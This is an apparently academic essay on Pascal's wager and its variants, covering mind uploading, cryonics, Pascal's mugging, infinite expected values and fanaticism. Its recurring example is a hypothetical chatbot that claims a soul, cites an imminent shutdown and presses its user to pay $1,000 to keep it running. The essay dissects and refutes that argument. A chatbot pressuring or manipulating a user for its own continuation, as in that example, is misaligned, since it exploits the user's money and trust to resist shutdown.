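Agar compares dismantling Alex to a restaurateur poisoning three of ten plates of pasta and serving one at random. The diner will probably be fine, but the restaurateur has still done something wrong. The comparison is slightly too neat, because the restaurateur knows that three plates contain poison, while the researcher's 0.3 is a judgment about an unsettled question. An equally informed colleague might say 0.03. The researcher also gets a better machine in return for the risk, while the restaurateur gets nothing. Still, if sparing Alex only means giving up some recycled components, Agar's advice to do so holds even at a credence much lower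 than 0.3.

It doesn't hold at every credence, and Agar doesn't claim that it does. He suggests 0.001 as a reasonable credence that a tree suffers when someone cuts it down, and thinks people who fell trees can generally ignore a chance that small. The chatbot's figure of one in a million is a thousand times smaller. The chatbot compensates for the lower probability by claiming to have an immortal soul, which gives an argument about harming a machine the enormous stakes of a religious wager.

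In Agar's other case, you have spent months exchanging messages with Sam, whom you met on a dating site, and then discover that Sam is an android. This time you are 0.7 confident that machines like Sam have minds. Agar thinks you may still have good reason to break things off, because of the 0.3 chance of spending your life with something that cannot feel anything for you. So he advises the researcher to act as though the machine might have a mind, and the person dating Sam to act as though Sam might not. His advice depends on what each person stands to lose as well as on the uncertainty.

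### Searle's Wager

Agar had already applied this kind of reasoning to whether a person would survive mind uploading, a hypothetical procedure that copies someone's whole psychology into a computer. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to adopt it and become vastly more intelligent. The philosopher John Searle has argued that no computer can think. He imagines sitting in a room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to hand back in reply to the ones he receives. His replies would pass for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese, and he thinks a computer running a program understands no more than he does. If Searle is right, an uploaded person has died and been replaced by a machine that merely behaves like them.

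Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, treats the dispute as Pascal treated the existence of God, without trying to settle it, and calls the result Searle's Wager. For simplicity, he assumes that uploading destroys the original brain.

| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is you, and it is conscious | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Do not upload | A: You live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows, and miss the greater ones | B: You live, with the same enhancements, and have escaped death |
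| Upload | C: You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | D: You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you |

You might be 80% confident that Kurzweil is right, which would be enough to defend his view vigorously in a seminar. Agar argues that a 20% chance that Kurzweil is wrong, or even a smaller one, makes uploading irrational. Unlike Pascal's wager, Agar's argument has no infinite prize, so it works only if D is much worse than B and C is not much better than A.

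Agar argues that D is much worse than B because the person choosing will have a great deal to lose. Uploading would require a complete understanding of the brain and a perfect way of converting it into computation. Before then, medicine is likely to reach what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add years of life faster than people use them up. De Grey thinks this could let people live for a thousand years. Someone with that prospect would be foolish to risk it by uploading, though Agar grants that a patient dying of an untreatable disease might rationally take the chance.

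Agar's argument about C and A begins with an example about money. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. He thinks the same is true of enhancement. People want to live longer, stay healthy, learn languages and play better bridge, and they could do all of that with a biological brain and modest help. Few of their present desires require an intellect the size of a planet. With such an intellect, they might even stop caring about what they care about now, and Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified at no longer caring about their children as at being unable to protect them.

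Agar doubts that a test could settle the matter first. If surgeons replaced the part of your brain that does arithmetic with a chip, you would probably notice no difference, even if the chip did no thinking. Asking people who have already uploaded wouldn't help either, because the machines would report being conscious whether or not Searle was right. The two probabilities at the head of the table are therefore as uncertain as the chatbot's, though philosophers have argued over these two for decades.

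Agar puts no numbers in the cells, but illustrative ones show what his argument depends on. Suppose staying biological is worth 100 to you whoever is right, death is worth 0, and uploading is worth C if you survive it. If p is your credence that you would survive, uploading has an expected value of p × C, so it is better than staying biological when C is greater than 100 / p.

| Credence that you would survive | An uploaded life must be worth more than |
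|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 80% | 125 |
| 95% | about 105 |
| 99% | about 101 |

At 80%, uploading is the better choice if C, the value of a successful upload, is more than 125, a quarter more than the value of the life you would otherwise have. Someone who shares Kurzweil's enthusiasm will put C far above that. If you think, as Agar sometimes suggests, that an uploaded life would be worse than a biological one, C is below 100 and refusing is better even if you are certain to survive. Doubt about whether computers can think changes an 80% believer's decision only if C is between 100 and 125; outside that range, their opinion of life as an upload settles it.

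If the figures express how much you value each outcome, they already include your modest desire for extra intelligence. A defender of Agar could still say that it is reckless to accept a 20% risk of death for a gain of that size, but that would mean replacing expected value with a more cautious rule, and Agar would have to defend the rule as well as the table.

### Levy's objections and Agar's reply

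The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that nobody could live by the principle Agar relies on, because if people ought to avoid any action that might entail death, they ought to avoid nearly everything. John Danaher, who followed the dispute in a series of articles for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives Levy's examples, which include crossing the road and getting a brain implant. The implant is more awkward for Agar because he would allow it. Implants are safe only if surgeons can replace parts of a brain without ending the person's consciousness, and there is some chance that they can't. Agar's table therefore leaves out a risk of death in the row where you keep your brain and accept some enhancements.

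Levy objects to a remark in Agar's 2010 book that a probability above zero "is all that the Wager requires". Agar repeats the remark in the 2011 article, but says in the next paragraph that a tiny probability might not be enough, because the rewards are finite. Levy's objection refutes the remark but is much weaker against this more careful position. Levy also argues that uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar recognises.

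As Danaher explains in the IEET series, Levy also accuses Agar of filling in the table with the values of two different people, when all the values should come from one. This matters because people in different circumstances value the same outcomes differently. Given a choice between £1 million for certain and a 1% chance of £150 million, most people would take the million, although the gamble is worth £1.5 million on average. A multimillionaire might well gamble, since another million would make little difference. When Agar asks how bad it would be to die, he has in mind someone in the future with centuries of healthy life ahead. When he asks how attractive the greater enhancements would be, he considers the tastes of people alive now, who would be satisfied with better bridge and a few languages. Someone who already had those things might want more.

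Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's summary in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar concedes that the probabilities matter and that uploading is irrational only if the risk of death is reasonably large. He then argues from intellectual modesty that the risk is large enough. If people who disagree with you about a fact have equally good access to it and no ulterior motive, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Searle and those who agree with him meet that description.

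To show what taking them seriously involves, Agar imagines an all-knowing being who offers you a bet on your deepest philosophical convictions. You win a small sum of money if they are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything in the world is physical, but he wouldn't stake his life on it. Danaher objects that this bet is only a more general form of Searle's Wager, so it can't support the original. A numerical example supports his objection. If the small sum would raise the value of your life from 100 to 101, you would need to be just over 99% confident to accept. Anyone less sure should refuse, but that doesn't settle what they should do if the prize were a life worth 200.

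Agar adds that a mind expanded on Kurzweil's scale might lose its individuality and acquire values that no human would recognise. He may be right, but this is a reason to give C a low value, and it would apply even if everyone agreed that computers can think. Modesty about philosophy can justify a substantial probability in the right-hand column, but the values in the cells need a separate argument.

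### The same doubt as an argument for uploading

Changing one figure reverses the advice. If you have a few months to live, staying biological might be worth 2 instead of 100. Even with a 20% chance of surviving the procedure, uploading is then the better choice if success would be worth more than 10. A salesman could therefore use the same uncertainty about whether an upload would be you to frighten a healthy person away from uploading and to urge a dying person towards it. A chatbot that knew its user's medical history could pick whichever argument suited its purpose.

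In a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a commenter turned the argument around for healthy people too. The commenter wrote that if one side may introduce an undetectable risk that uploading annihilates your mind, the other side may introduce an undetectable risk that your mind will be annihilated unless you upload. Perhaps, the commenter suggested, minds regularly vanish a few hours after birth without anyone noticing. Another participant asked whether this was really as likely as the suggestion that uploading doesn't work. It surely isn't, since the commenter made it up, while experts defend the claim that uploading doesn't work. But by comparing likelihoods, the participant conceded that the probabilities need defending and that mere possibility is not enough.

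A storyteller can also argue the case without numbers, by filling in the disputed cell. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a psychological study of attitudes to uploading, gave participants a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy their functions to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. The researchers had the body die so that nobody would think there were two copies of his mind. The story is reasonable for a survey that isn't trying to settle what happens to him, but a reader who accepts "he wakes up" has already accepted that the upload is conscious and that it is the scientist. A persuader could put the same two assumptions into a sentence about what you will see when you open your eyes.

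Cryonics companies already sell a wager of this kind. They freeze people who have just died, in the hope that later technology will revive them. Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, sums up the basic case: it might not work, but what do you have to lose? The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* sets out that case with scores.

| | Cryonics works | Cryonics does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
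| Bet on it | Revived (+1) | Dead, money wasted (−0.5) | +0.5 |
| Bet against it | Missed a revival (−1) | Dead (0) | −1 |

The totals favour freezing, but they come from adding each row without weighting the columns by their probabilities, which assumes that cryonics is as likely to work as not. The same article says there is a "probably good" chance that it is a one-way trip. If p is the chance that cryonics works, betting on it scores 1.5p − 0.5 and betting against it scores −p, so on the article's figures freezing is better only if p is above 20%. That threshold is too low, because someone who isn't frozen ends up dead in both columns, and scoring one of those deaths at −1 counts the value of revival twice. If both score 0, p has to be above a third. A person who values revival hundreds of times more than the money could still favour freezing at a much lower probability, but would have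 to put that figure in the table.

### Signs of a badly built table

A table with only two rows usually leaves out an option. Agar considers keeping the original brain alongside the copy, which removes the risk of death, but rejects this because he fears what the uploads might do to the people who stay biological. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) raises another option, gradual uploading. Imagine that engineers replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job, until after 100 months no biological brain remains. It is hard to name a month in which he died. Chalmers would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain all at once, but he is reasonably confident that he would survive a gradual one. Agar counts both as uploading, but if your credence in surviving is 80% for the sudden procedure and 95% for the gradual one, they need separate rows, and the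 gradual one has to be worth only about 105.

Missing columns are harder to spot. Agar's columns leave out an upload that is conscious but isn't you, although he says his alternatives are "more clearly binary" than Pascal's because you either survive uploading or you don't. Chalmers asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be you. He illustrates the second question with a procedure that leaves the brain intact. The man who walks out of the clinic seems to be the original, and the computer seems to contain a copy. If the copy isn't him while he is alive, it is unclear why destroying his brain would turn it into him. Chalmers also reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view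 that the person dies. If you put the chance that computers can think at 80%, and the chance that a conscious upload would be you at 60%, your chance of survival is 48% rather than 80%, and an uploaded life must be worth more than 208.

The easiest cost to leave out is the one the listener is certain to pay. Dennis Kowalski, the president of the Cryonics Institute, calls cryonics a Pascal's wager in Policygenius' *Meet the people who want to live — & keep their wealth — forever*, and says, "You have nothing to lose and everything to gain." The Prindle Institute's article puts the price at $48,000 to $200,000, money that could otherwise go to the person's family or to charity. An average can also hide a cost. *Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* estimates that signing up at the age of 20 is worth $18 million on average, and recommends doing it immediately. A few enormous successes produce that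 average, but the median result is a loss of $100,000, so at least half of the simulated customers end up worse off.

A deadline removes the row for waiting to find out more. If the chatbot's user waited, she might learn whether the company plans to switch the chatbot off, or whether thousands of other people have received the same message, though she would not learn whether it has a soul. Some deadlines are real, such as a dying patient's, so she should write down the source of the deadline as she would for any other entry. If the chatbot says it will be shut down at midnight, she can add a row for asking the company in the morning.

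## Checking the probabilities and the infinite values

A listener can often refute a wager-style argument without rejecting expected value reasoning, because the calculation itself is wrong. The chatbot's user can check whether an opposite possibility cancels out the one the chatbot describes, whether her credence should fall as the stake rises, whether expected value can still rank her options if the stake is infinite, and whether the probability has any support.

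### Opposite possibilities

Pascal's table has a single column for God. Denis Diderot complained in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way", and philosophers have proposed columns for other gods ever since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them consider this "many gods" objection the most important one to the table. Mackie pointed out that the one true church might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed how easily anyone can invent more candidates by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If each of these gods offers an infinite reward, the argument for Catholicism works equally well for its competitors and for atheism.

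Pascal's defenders reply that the candidates are not equally probable. Jeff Jordan dismisses the outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis, and that we should favour it for the same reason scientists favour the simplest theory that fits their data. Schlesinger adds that we should break ties between options with infinite expected value by choosing the one most likely to yield the infinite reward.

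In *Pascal's Wager: a Reason to Hesitate* (2022), Amos Wollen tests that rule on an invented believer named Lenny. Lenny grew up in a cult whose god sends any follower who knowingly engages in critical thinking to an everlasting oven. He gives the cult a credence of 3%, more than he gives any other religion, so under the rule he should convert. After that he can never reconsider, because considering another religion would require critical thinking. Wollen grants that a defender could count the lost freedom against converting, or say that 3% is far too high. A chatbot could use the cult's tactic by claiming that her doubts injure its soul. That claim would be another unsourced entry in the table, and it would discourage her from checking the others.

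Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, extend the many-gods objection to finite stakes. They continue Bostrom's dialogue by having a stranger interrupt as Pascal is about to pay. The stranger suggests that if Pascal refuses, one of the mugger's friends might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been insisting that outlandish things have some probability, and he can't explain why this one should have less than his own offer. His trick was to draw Pascal's attention to a remote chance of reward for paying without mentioning the remote chances of reward for refusing.

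On this view, Pascal may ignore the mugger's offer, whatever its probability, because something of equal size balances it. Hiller and Hasan don't want to ignore small chances in general. A short drive has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference.

The table for the $1,000 case needs one more column, for the possibility that the chatbot has a soul trapped in the machine and that switching the machine off would release it.

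| | Running the system protects its soul | Running the system harms its soul | It has no soul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The soul is safe, and she loses $1,000 | The soul comes to harm, and she loses $1,000 | She loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | The soul comes to harm | The soul is safe | She loses nothing |

If p and q are the probabilities of the first two columns, and V is how much better it is for the soul to be safe than harmed, then paying is the better choice only if (p − q) × V is more than $1,000. With p at one in a million and q at zero, V has to exceed $1 billion, as before. If q is nine in 10 million, V has to exceed $10 billion. If p and q are equal, no V is large enough, and if q is larger than p, raising V strengthens the case for refusing. The choice now depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody knows, and the chatbot has said nothing about q.

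Yudkowsky anticipated this defence in 2007 and thought it failed against finite stakes. Infinite rewards are easy to cancel because they are all the same size, but finite ones have to cancel exactly. If p exceeds q by one part in a trillion, the mugger only has to multiply his promise by a trillion. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that even if the two probabilities had started out equal, the mugger's words would have made them unequal. A man who says he will save people if you pay is at least slightly more likely to do that than to kill them. As one commenter on the 2007 post wrote, people tend to keep their word more often than chance would dictate.

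Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's testimony counts against him, because a con man has more need of a wallet than a being who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss. If such a being were, say, a thousand times less likely than an ordinary swindler to make this request in an alley, hearing it should divide the odds that the mugger has these powers by a thousand. This is a good reason to think he has no powers, but it doesn't settle what he would do if he had them, which was Yudkowsky's point. Hiller and Hasan also say that Pascal has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing. But having no reason to believe in a difference is weaker than having a reason to believe there is none, and a mugger can exploit that gap by promising an unlimited reward.

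The chatbot has less basis for its claim than the mugger, who would at least know his own intentions. Its statements about its soul come from its training and instructions, and nothing in either seems to depend on whether running a computer is good or bad for souls. If it would produce the same sentence either way, the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the sentence is if the claim is true than if it is false) is 1, and hearing the sentence does not change p or q. An experiment by Kim, Street and colleagues supports this, since they made models claim souls by adding a pattern to their internal activity. A religious user may have teachings about souls that favour one possibility over the other, but many traditions hold that a soul leaves the body at death, which gives little reason to keep the machine on.

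### Promises that grow faster than doubt

Bostrom's Pascal loses because he gives a single probability for promises of every size. The Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue won't do that. He compares it to a game of naming the higher number, which the player who goes second always wins. He offers a formula instead, in which the probability that the mugger delivers x days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

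The probability that the mugger will keep a promise of one day is about one in a billion, and it is lower for larger promises. Multiplying the formula by x gives the expected number of days. This stays below a millionth of a day however much the mugger promises, so Pascal thinks his wallet is safe.

The mugger asks Pascal to value the offer before hearing how many days it contains. To do this, Pascal also needs the probability that the mugger will promise any particular number of days, n. He guesses 1/2ⁿ, which gives one day a probability of a half, two days a quarter, and so on. Adding up every possible promise, weighted by both probabilities, gives a couple of billionths of a day.

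Then the mugger's boss arrives. She has arranged that whenever the mugger would offer n days, 2ⁿ colleagues silently promise Pascal the same. The factor of 2ⁿ cancels the 1/2ⁿ in Pascal's guess, so promises of n days now contribute n / (10⁶ × (n + 1,000)) to the total. As n grows, that contribution approaches one millionth. Adding infinitely many such terms gives a sum that diverges, meaning it eventually exceeds any finite number. Pascal objects that the story about the colleagues is crazy and gives it a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum still diverges when divided by 1,000 quadrillion.

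Pascal can repair the sum by replacing x in his formula with 2ˣ, so that his credence falls much faster than the promises grow. The total is finite again, and tiny. But when the mugger asks why Pascal didn't use that formula in the first place, Pascal admits that his only reason is that it keeps the sum from diverging, which makes the change look ad hoc. Refusing to give any formula looks no better to the mugger, who asks what else Pascal will refuse to assign probabilities to.

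The complaint is only partly fair. Pascal had judged how likely one man was to keep his promise, and he can reasonably make a new judgment when he hears a new story about a boss and her staff. But if he chooses each formula to protect his wallet, the mugger can always invent a more powerful boss, and the exchange never ends. Pascal needs a reason, independent of the mugger's offer, to think that the probability of a promise being kept falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

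A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't always make a mugger's claim improbable enough to offset the payoff he promises. In the model that worries Yudkowsky, each bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its starting probability. That is enough if the mugger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, because a full description of him and the universe he comes from probably takes more than 332 bits, which brings the probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But to offset a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the description would have to be about a googol bits long. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's 1,000 quadrillion days are too few to raise the problem, since he would happily put the probability that a stranger has magic powers below one in 1,000 quadrillion.

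The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a further penalty, based on how rarely anyone decides the fate of a great many others. If a mugger can save N people on your say-so, the world contains at least N people, and only a few of them can be in your position. Before you look at any evidence, your chance of being one of those few is roughly one in N. Multiplying that chance by N lives cancels the N, so a promise to save a googolplex lives is worth no more than a promise to save a thousand. Unlike with Pascal's second formula, there is a reason to adopt this penalty besides wanting to keep the wallet.

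But it may leave you unable to learn. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky and appearing in the gap at a keyboard. You still refuse, because no experience a human brain can have is strong enough evidence to overcome odds of a googolplex to one. Then a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. You reject them too, because they imply that we could have a googolplex descendants and that people alive now could affect whether those descendants ever exist.

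A more careful application takes the evidence into account. If the torn sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is not, the expected number of lives saved rises from about one to about a billion, and you hand over the five dollars though you remain almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky found this "overly clever" and said that if the sky really opened, he would question the reasoning that had produced such a small probability. He still thought Hanson's penalty, combined with a complexity penalty, was the best proposal available, though he called the problem wide open. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, also defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalising large claims still leaves some low-probability bets worth taking.

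Hanson's penalty doesn't clearly help the chatbot's user. It applies to claims about deciding the fate of vast numbers of people, whereas she is deciding the fate of one chatbot. It isn't unusual for one person to affect one other being, even one that would live for a trillion years. She can still ask how her credence changes when the claim grows. Suppose she gives a one in a million chance to a stake of $1 billion, so the expected value of paying is $1,000, and the chatbot then claims a stake a thousand times larger. If her credence falls to one in a billion, the chatbot has gained nothing. If it falls to one in 10 billion, the expected value of paying drops to $100. The chatbot needs her to keep her old credence when it makes a larger claim, so she should form a new one each time the claim changes.

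### Tossing a coin over an infinite reward

Hájek (2003) argues in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant all his premises. Suppose you toss a fair coin and bet on God only if it lands heads. You have a 50% chance of getting an infinite expected value and a 50% chance of getting a finite one. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as betting on God outright. The same is true if you bet on God only when a die lands on six, or only when your lottery ticket wins. Philosophers call these mixed strategies because a random event determines which option you take.

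The problem arises even if you don't flip a coin to decide whether to bet on God. If you ignore Pascal and go for a beer, there is still some small chance that you will end up betting on God, and multiplying that chance by infinity gives infinity. The same is true if you worship the devil, since you might convert one day. Every action therefore has the same infinite expected value, and comparing expected values gives you no reason to choose religion over anything else. Pascal's argument was strong because the infinite reward made the exact probability of God's existence irrelevant, but the same multiplication also makes it irrelevant how likely you are to bet on him.

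The chatbot has this problem whenever it claims that its soul is infinitely valuable. If the user goes to bed instead of paying, she might still change her mind and pay in the morning. On the chatbot's own arithmetic, that possibility gives going to bed an infinite expected value too.

Schlesinger's rule would break this tie too, since betting on God outright gives the best chance of salvation. Hájek finds the rule plausible but notes that Pascal never used it, so it belongs to a different argument. Bradley Monton defends Pascal's original argument in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011). If the coin lands tails, you are back where you started and have the same reason to toss it again, so sooner or later it will land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Robertson, who uses a die with four sides, then nine, then 16, and so on. The chance of betting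 on God falls so quickly from one roll to the next that the chance of ever doing so is only a half.

A more thorough repair replaces the symbol ∞ with infinite numbers of different sizes. The mathematician John Conway devised the surreal numbers, which include the ordinary numbers and infinite ones that obey the same rules of arithmetic. One of the infinite numbers is ω (omega). Half of ω is less than ω, and ω + 1 is more. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) builds a version of expected value on these numbers. If salvation is worth ω, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on God is worth about half as much as betting on God outright, and drinking a beer that has a small chance of leading to salvation is worth much less.

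But once the size of a probability matters again, Pascal's argument depends on the evidence. Chen and Rubio illustrate this with three gods. Zeus rewards his own followers with ω and punishes everyone else with −ω. Athena rewards everybody. Apollo rewards atheists and punishes everyone else. If there are no gods, an ordinary life is worth 100.

| Credence in Zeus, Athena, Apollo and no god | Value of following Zeus | Value of atheism |
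|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The first person should worship Zeus and the second should be an atheist, so each has to look at the evidence for the different gods, which the wager was supposed to make unnecessary. In the chatbot case, paying is worth (p − q) × ω − 1,000. If p is greater than q by any ordinary amount, the user should pay everything she has, and if q is greater, she should pay nothing. So even with the repair, she still has to work out which probability is larger.

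It has other drawbacks. Hájek reads Pascal as saying that nothing could improve on salvation, but in Chen and Rubio's theory ω plus an apple is more than ω. Chen and Rubio accept that their infinity may not be Pascal's, and they doubt that anyone should be indifferent to the apple. Their theory covers only finite lists of possibilities, so it can't yet evaluate the endless list of promises in Hiller and Hasan's alley.

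Some infinities in the surreal numbers are infinitely larger than others, so a persuader can promise a larger infinite reward. When Chen and Rubio let Apollo offer a reward infinitely larger than anything at stake with the other gods, atheism becomes the best choice for the first person in the table, who is only 10% confident that Apollo exists. Worshipping Zeus is best again only if that credence is infinitesimal, above zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction. This is Pascal's mugging with larger numbers, and the defence is again to lower the credence as fast as the promised reward grows.

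Even if you reject the infinite stake, you may still give Pascal's premises a tiny credence, such as one in a trillion. Multiplying that by infinity still gives infinity, so all your options tie again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this Pascal's Revenge. If you also give some credence to an infinite loss, the calculation contains infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. These are serious problems for decision theory, but they don't support the chatbot's argument, because neither favors paying over your other options.

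### Probabilities made up on demand

The user had no opinion about immortal souls in software until the chatbot suggested a probability of one in a million. She might have accepted one in a billion just as readily. Some philosophers think that when reason can't settle a question, a person can rationally have no probability for it, and that supplying one means pretending to have evidence. Without a probability, she can't calculate an expected value. Pascal's first table, which needs no probabilities, doesn't help either, because paying costs $1,000.

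Someone who feels obliged to give a number can still ask how much weight it deserves. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, objected to donors multiplying several guesses together and giving to whichever charity had the highest result. He proposed treating any estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with what you already knew about things of that kind.

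His simplest illustration was a beer-rating website that added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three real five-star reviews therefore scored about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored about 4.70. The first beer had the higher raw average, but three reviews are weak evidence, so the formula kept its score close to 3.66.

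For charities and muggers, Karnofsky uses two bell curves. One describes how much good your actions usually do, and the other how far the new estimate might be wrong. The adjusted estimate is an average of the two centres, with more weight on the narrower curve. Suppose the first curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (its typical spread) of 1. If someone claims that an action is worth X, on evidence so poor that the error is typically as large as X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). For large claims this is close to 1/X, so a larger claim has a smaller adjusted value.

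Suppose the user has found that spending $1,000 usually does between $1,000 worth of good and $1,000 worth of harm, so one unit is $1,000. The chatbot sticks to its probability of one in a million and keeps raising the value it claims for its soul.

| Claimed value of the soul | Expected gain from paying, by the chatbot's calculation | Expected gain after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1,000 | $500 |
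| $10 billion | $10,000 | $99 |
| $1 trillion | $1,000,000 | $1 |

All of the adjusted figures are below the $1,000 she would spend. If better evidence reduced the typical error in the $10,000 estimate to $1,000, the adjusted gain would be $5,000, and she should pay. Karnofsky warns against simply assuming that an estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless and multiplying it by the remaining 0.01%. This is less cautious than it sounds, because it only divides the claim by 10,000, and the mugger can multiply the claim by more than that.

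Karnofsky thinks a formal adjustment is rarely possible in practice, because it is hard to say what counts as a thing of that kind. The user could compare the chatbot's request with other uses of $1,000, with other appeals from strangers, or with other claims that something has a soul, each of which would give a different starting point. He relies on habits of judgment instead. He demands more evidence the more someone asks of him, and gives more weight to a conclusion that several unrelated lines of reasoning support. Five theories of consciousness would not provide that support if none of them bears on whether a soul survives a shutdown.

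The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting under the post, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates but said that a bell curve was the wrong shape for Pascal's mugging. Bell curves treat extreme values as almost impossible. A value ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10²² times less likely than one at the centre, so using a bell curve effectively rules out the mugger's claim in advance. The chatbot's claim is also not much like a measurement that could be somewhat too high or too low, because the soul either exists, with all its value, or doesn't. If the user is convinced that the chance is one in a million whatever the soul is worth, her expected gain rises in proportion to the claimed value, and this kind of adjustment won't prevent that.

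Karnofsky trusted his intuitions about such cases more than his formula. The adjustment protects people who already believe that enormous values become rare faster than they become large. There is good evidence for that belief about charities, because people can eventually measure their results, but there is no such record for the value of souls. If a user has thought it over and still believes that paying is slightly more likely to help the soul than to harm it, and that the chance doesn't shrink as the stake grows, a finite calculation still favors paying.

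## Choosing a rule for tiny chances of enormous outcomes

If a wager passes all of these checks, the chatbot's user can no longer object to the arithmetic, but she can still object to basing her decision on it. To do so, she needs a rule for tiny chances of enormous outcomes. Philosophers have proposed several, and each leads to something absurd in at least one case. She should choose one before the conversation starts, because a persuader who learns which rule she follows can show her the case where it gives the most absurd result. If she then picks a replacement on the spot, the persuader's examples will influence her choice.

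### What fanaticism commits you to

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough to make a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, better than v for certain. Expected value reasoning implies fanaticism, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough. But you can be a fanatic without following expected value reasoning. Someone cautious who insists on a reward a thousand times greater than v/ε is still a fanatic, because a large enough promise will persuade her.

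Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One would certainly save a person from malaria with the money. The other does speculative research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the very distant future, and there is a minute chance that your donation would lead to infinitely many happy lives. Expected value reasoning favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still favour it if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria. Wilkinson defends this conclusion despite sharing the intuition that it can't be right.

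The definition also explains why fanatics look easy to exploit. Whatever credence a victim admits to, someone can promise a payoff large enough to persuade her. But a fanatical user doesn't have to pay the chatbot. If another long shot, such as a research project, has a better chance of doing as much good with her $1,000, she should fund that instead, though she would then be refusing the chatbot only because she had found a better wager.

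### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that people shouldn't trust their dislike of fanaticism, because they handle small probabilities badly. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. Many people rate an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These are mistakes, but counting cases, as insurers do, can expose a mistake about a 1% risk, whereas no count could show that people are wrong to neglect one chance in 10¹⁰⁰.

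A better argument starts with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and keeps 99.9% of the chance you had, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10²², and you die that night.

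There are three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). You can hold that at some point no increase in the reward makes up for a slight drop in its probability, which they call timidity. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The exact numbers don't matter, since any series of small enough steps leads to the same three options. A persuader could also use such a series, asking for agreement to one trade at a time and never giving the listener an obvious place to stop.

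Wilkinson argues that the timid must accept one of two absurd results. Suppose you would not give up $1,000 of good for a one-in-a-million chance of any reward, however large. If you would give up one cent of good for some reward at those odds, then multiplying both values by 100,000 reverses your verdict, although only the scale has changed. If you would not give up even one cent, the problem is worse. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that an astronomical reward at the lower one is no better than a trivial reward at the higher one. A verdict that changes with scale is fairly easy to accept for money, which matters less to people the more they have. But Wilkinson's argument concerns moral value, and a saved life doesn't seem to matter less because many other people are alive.

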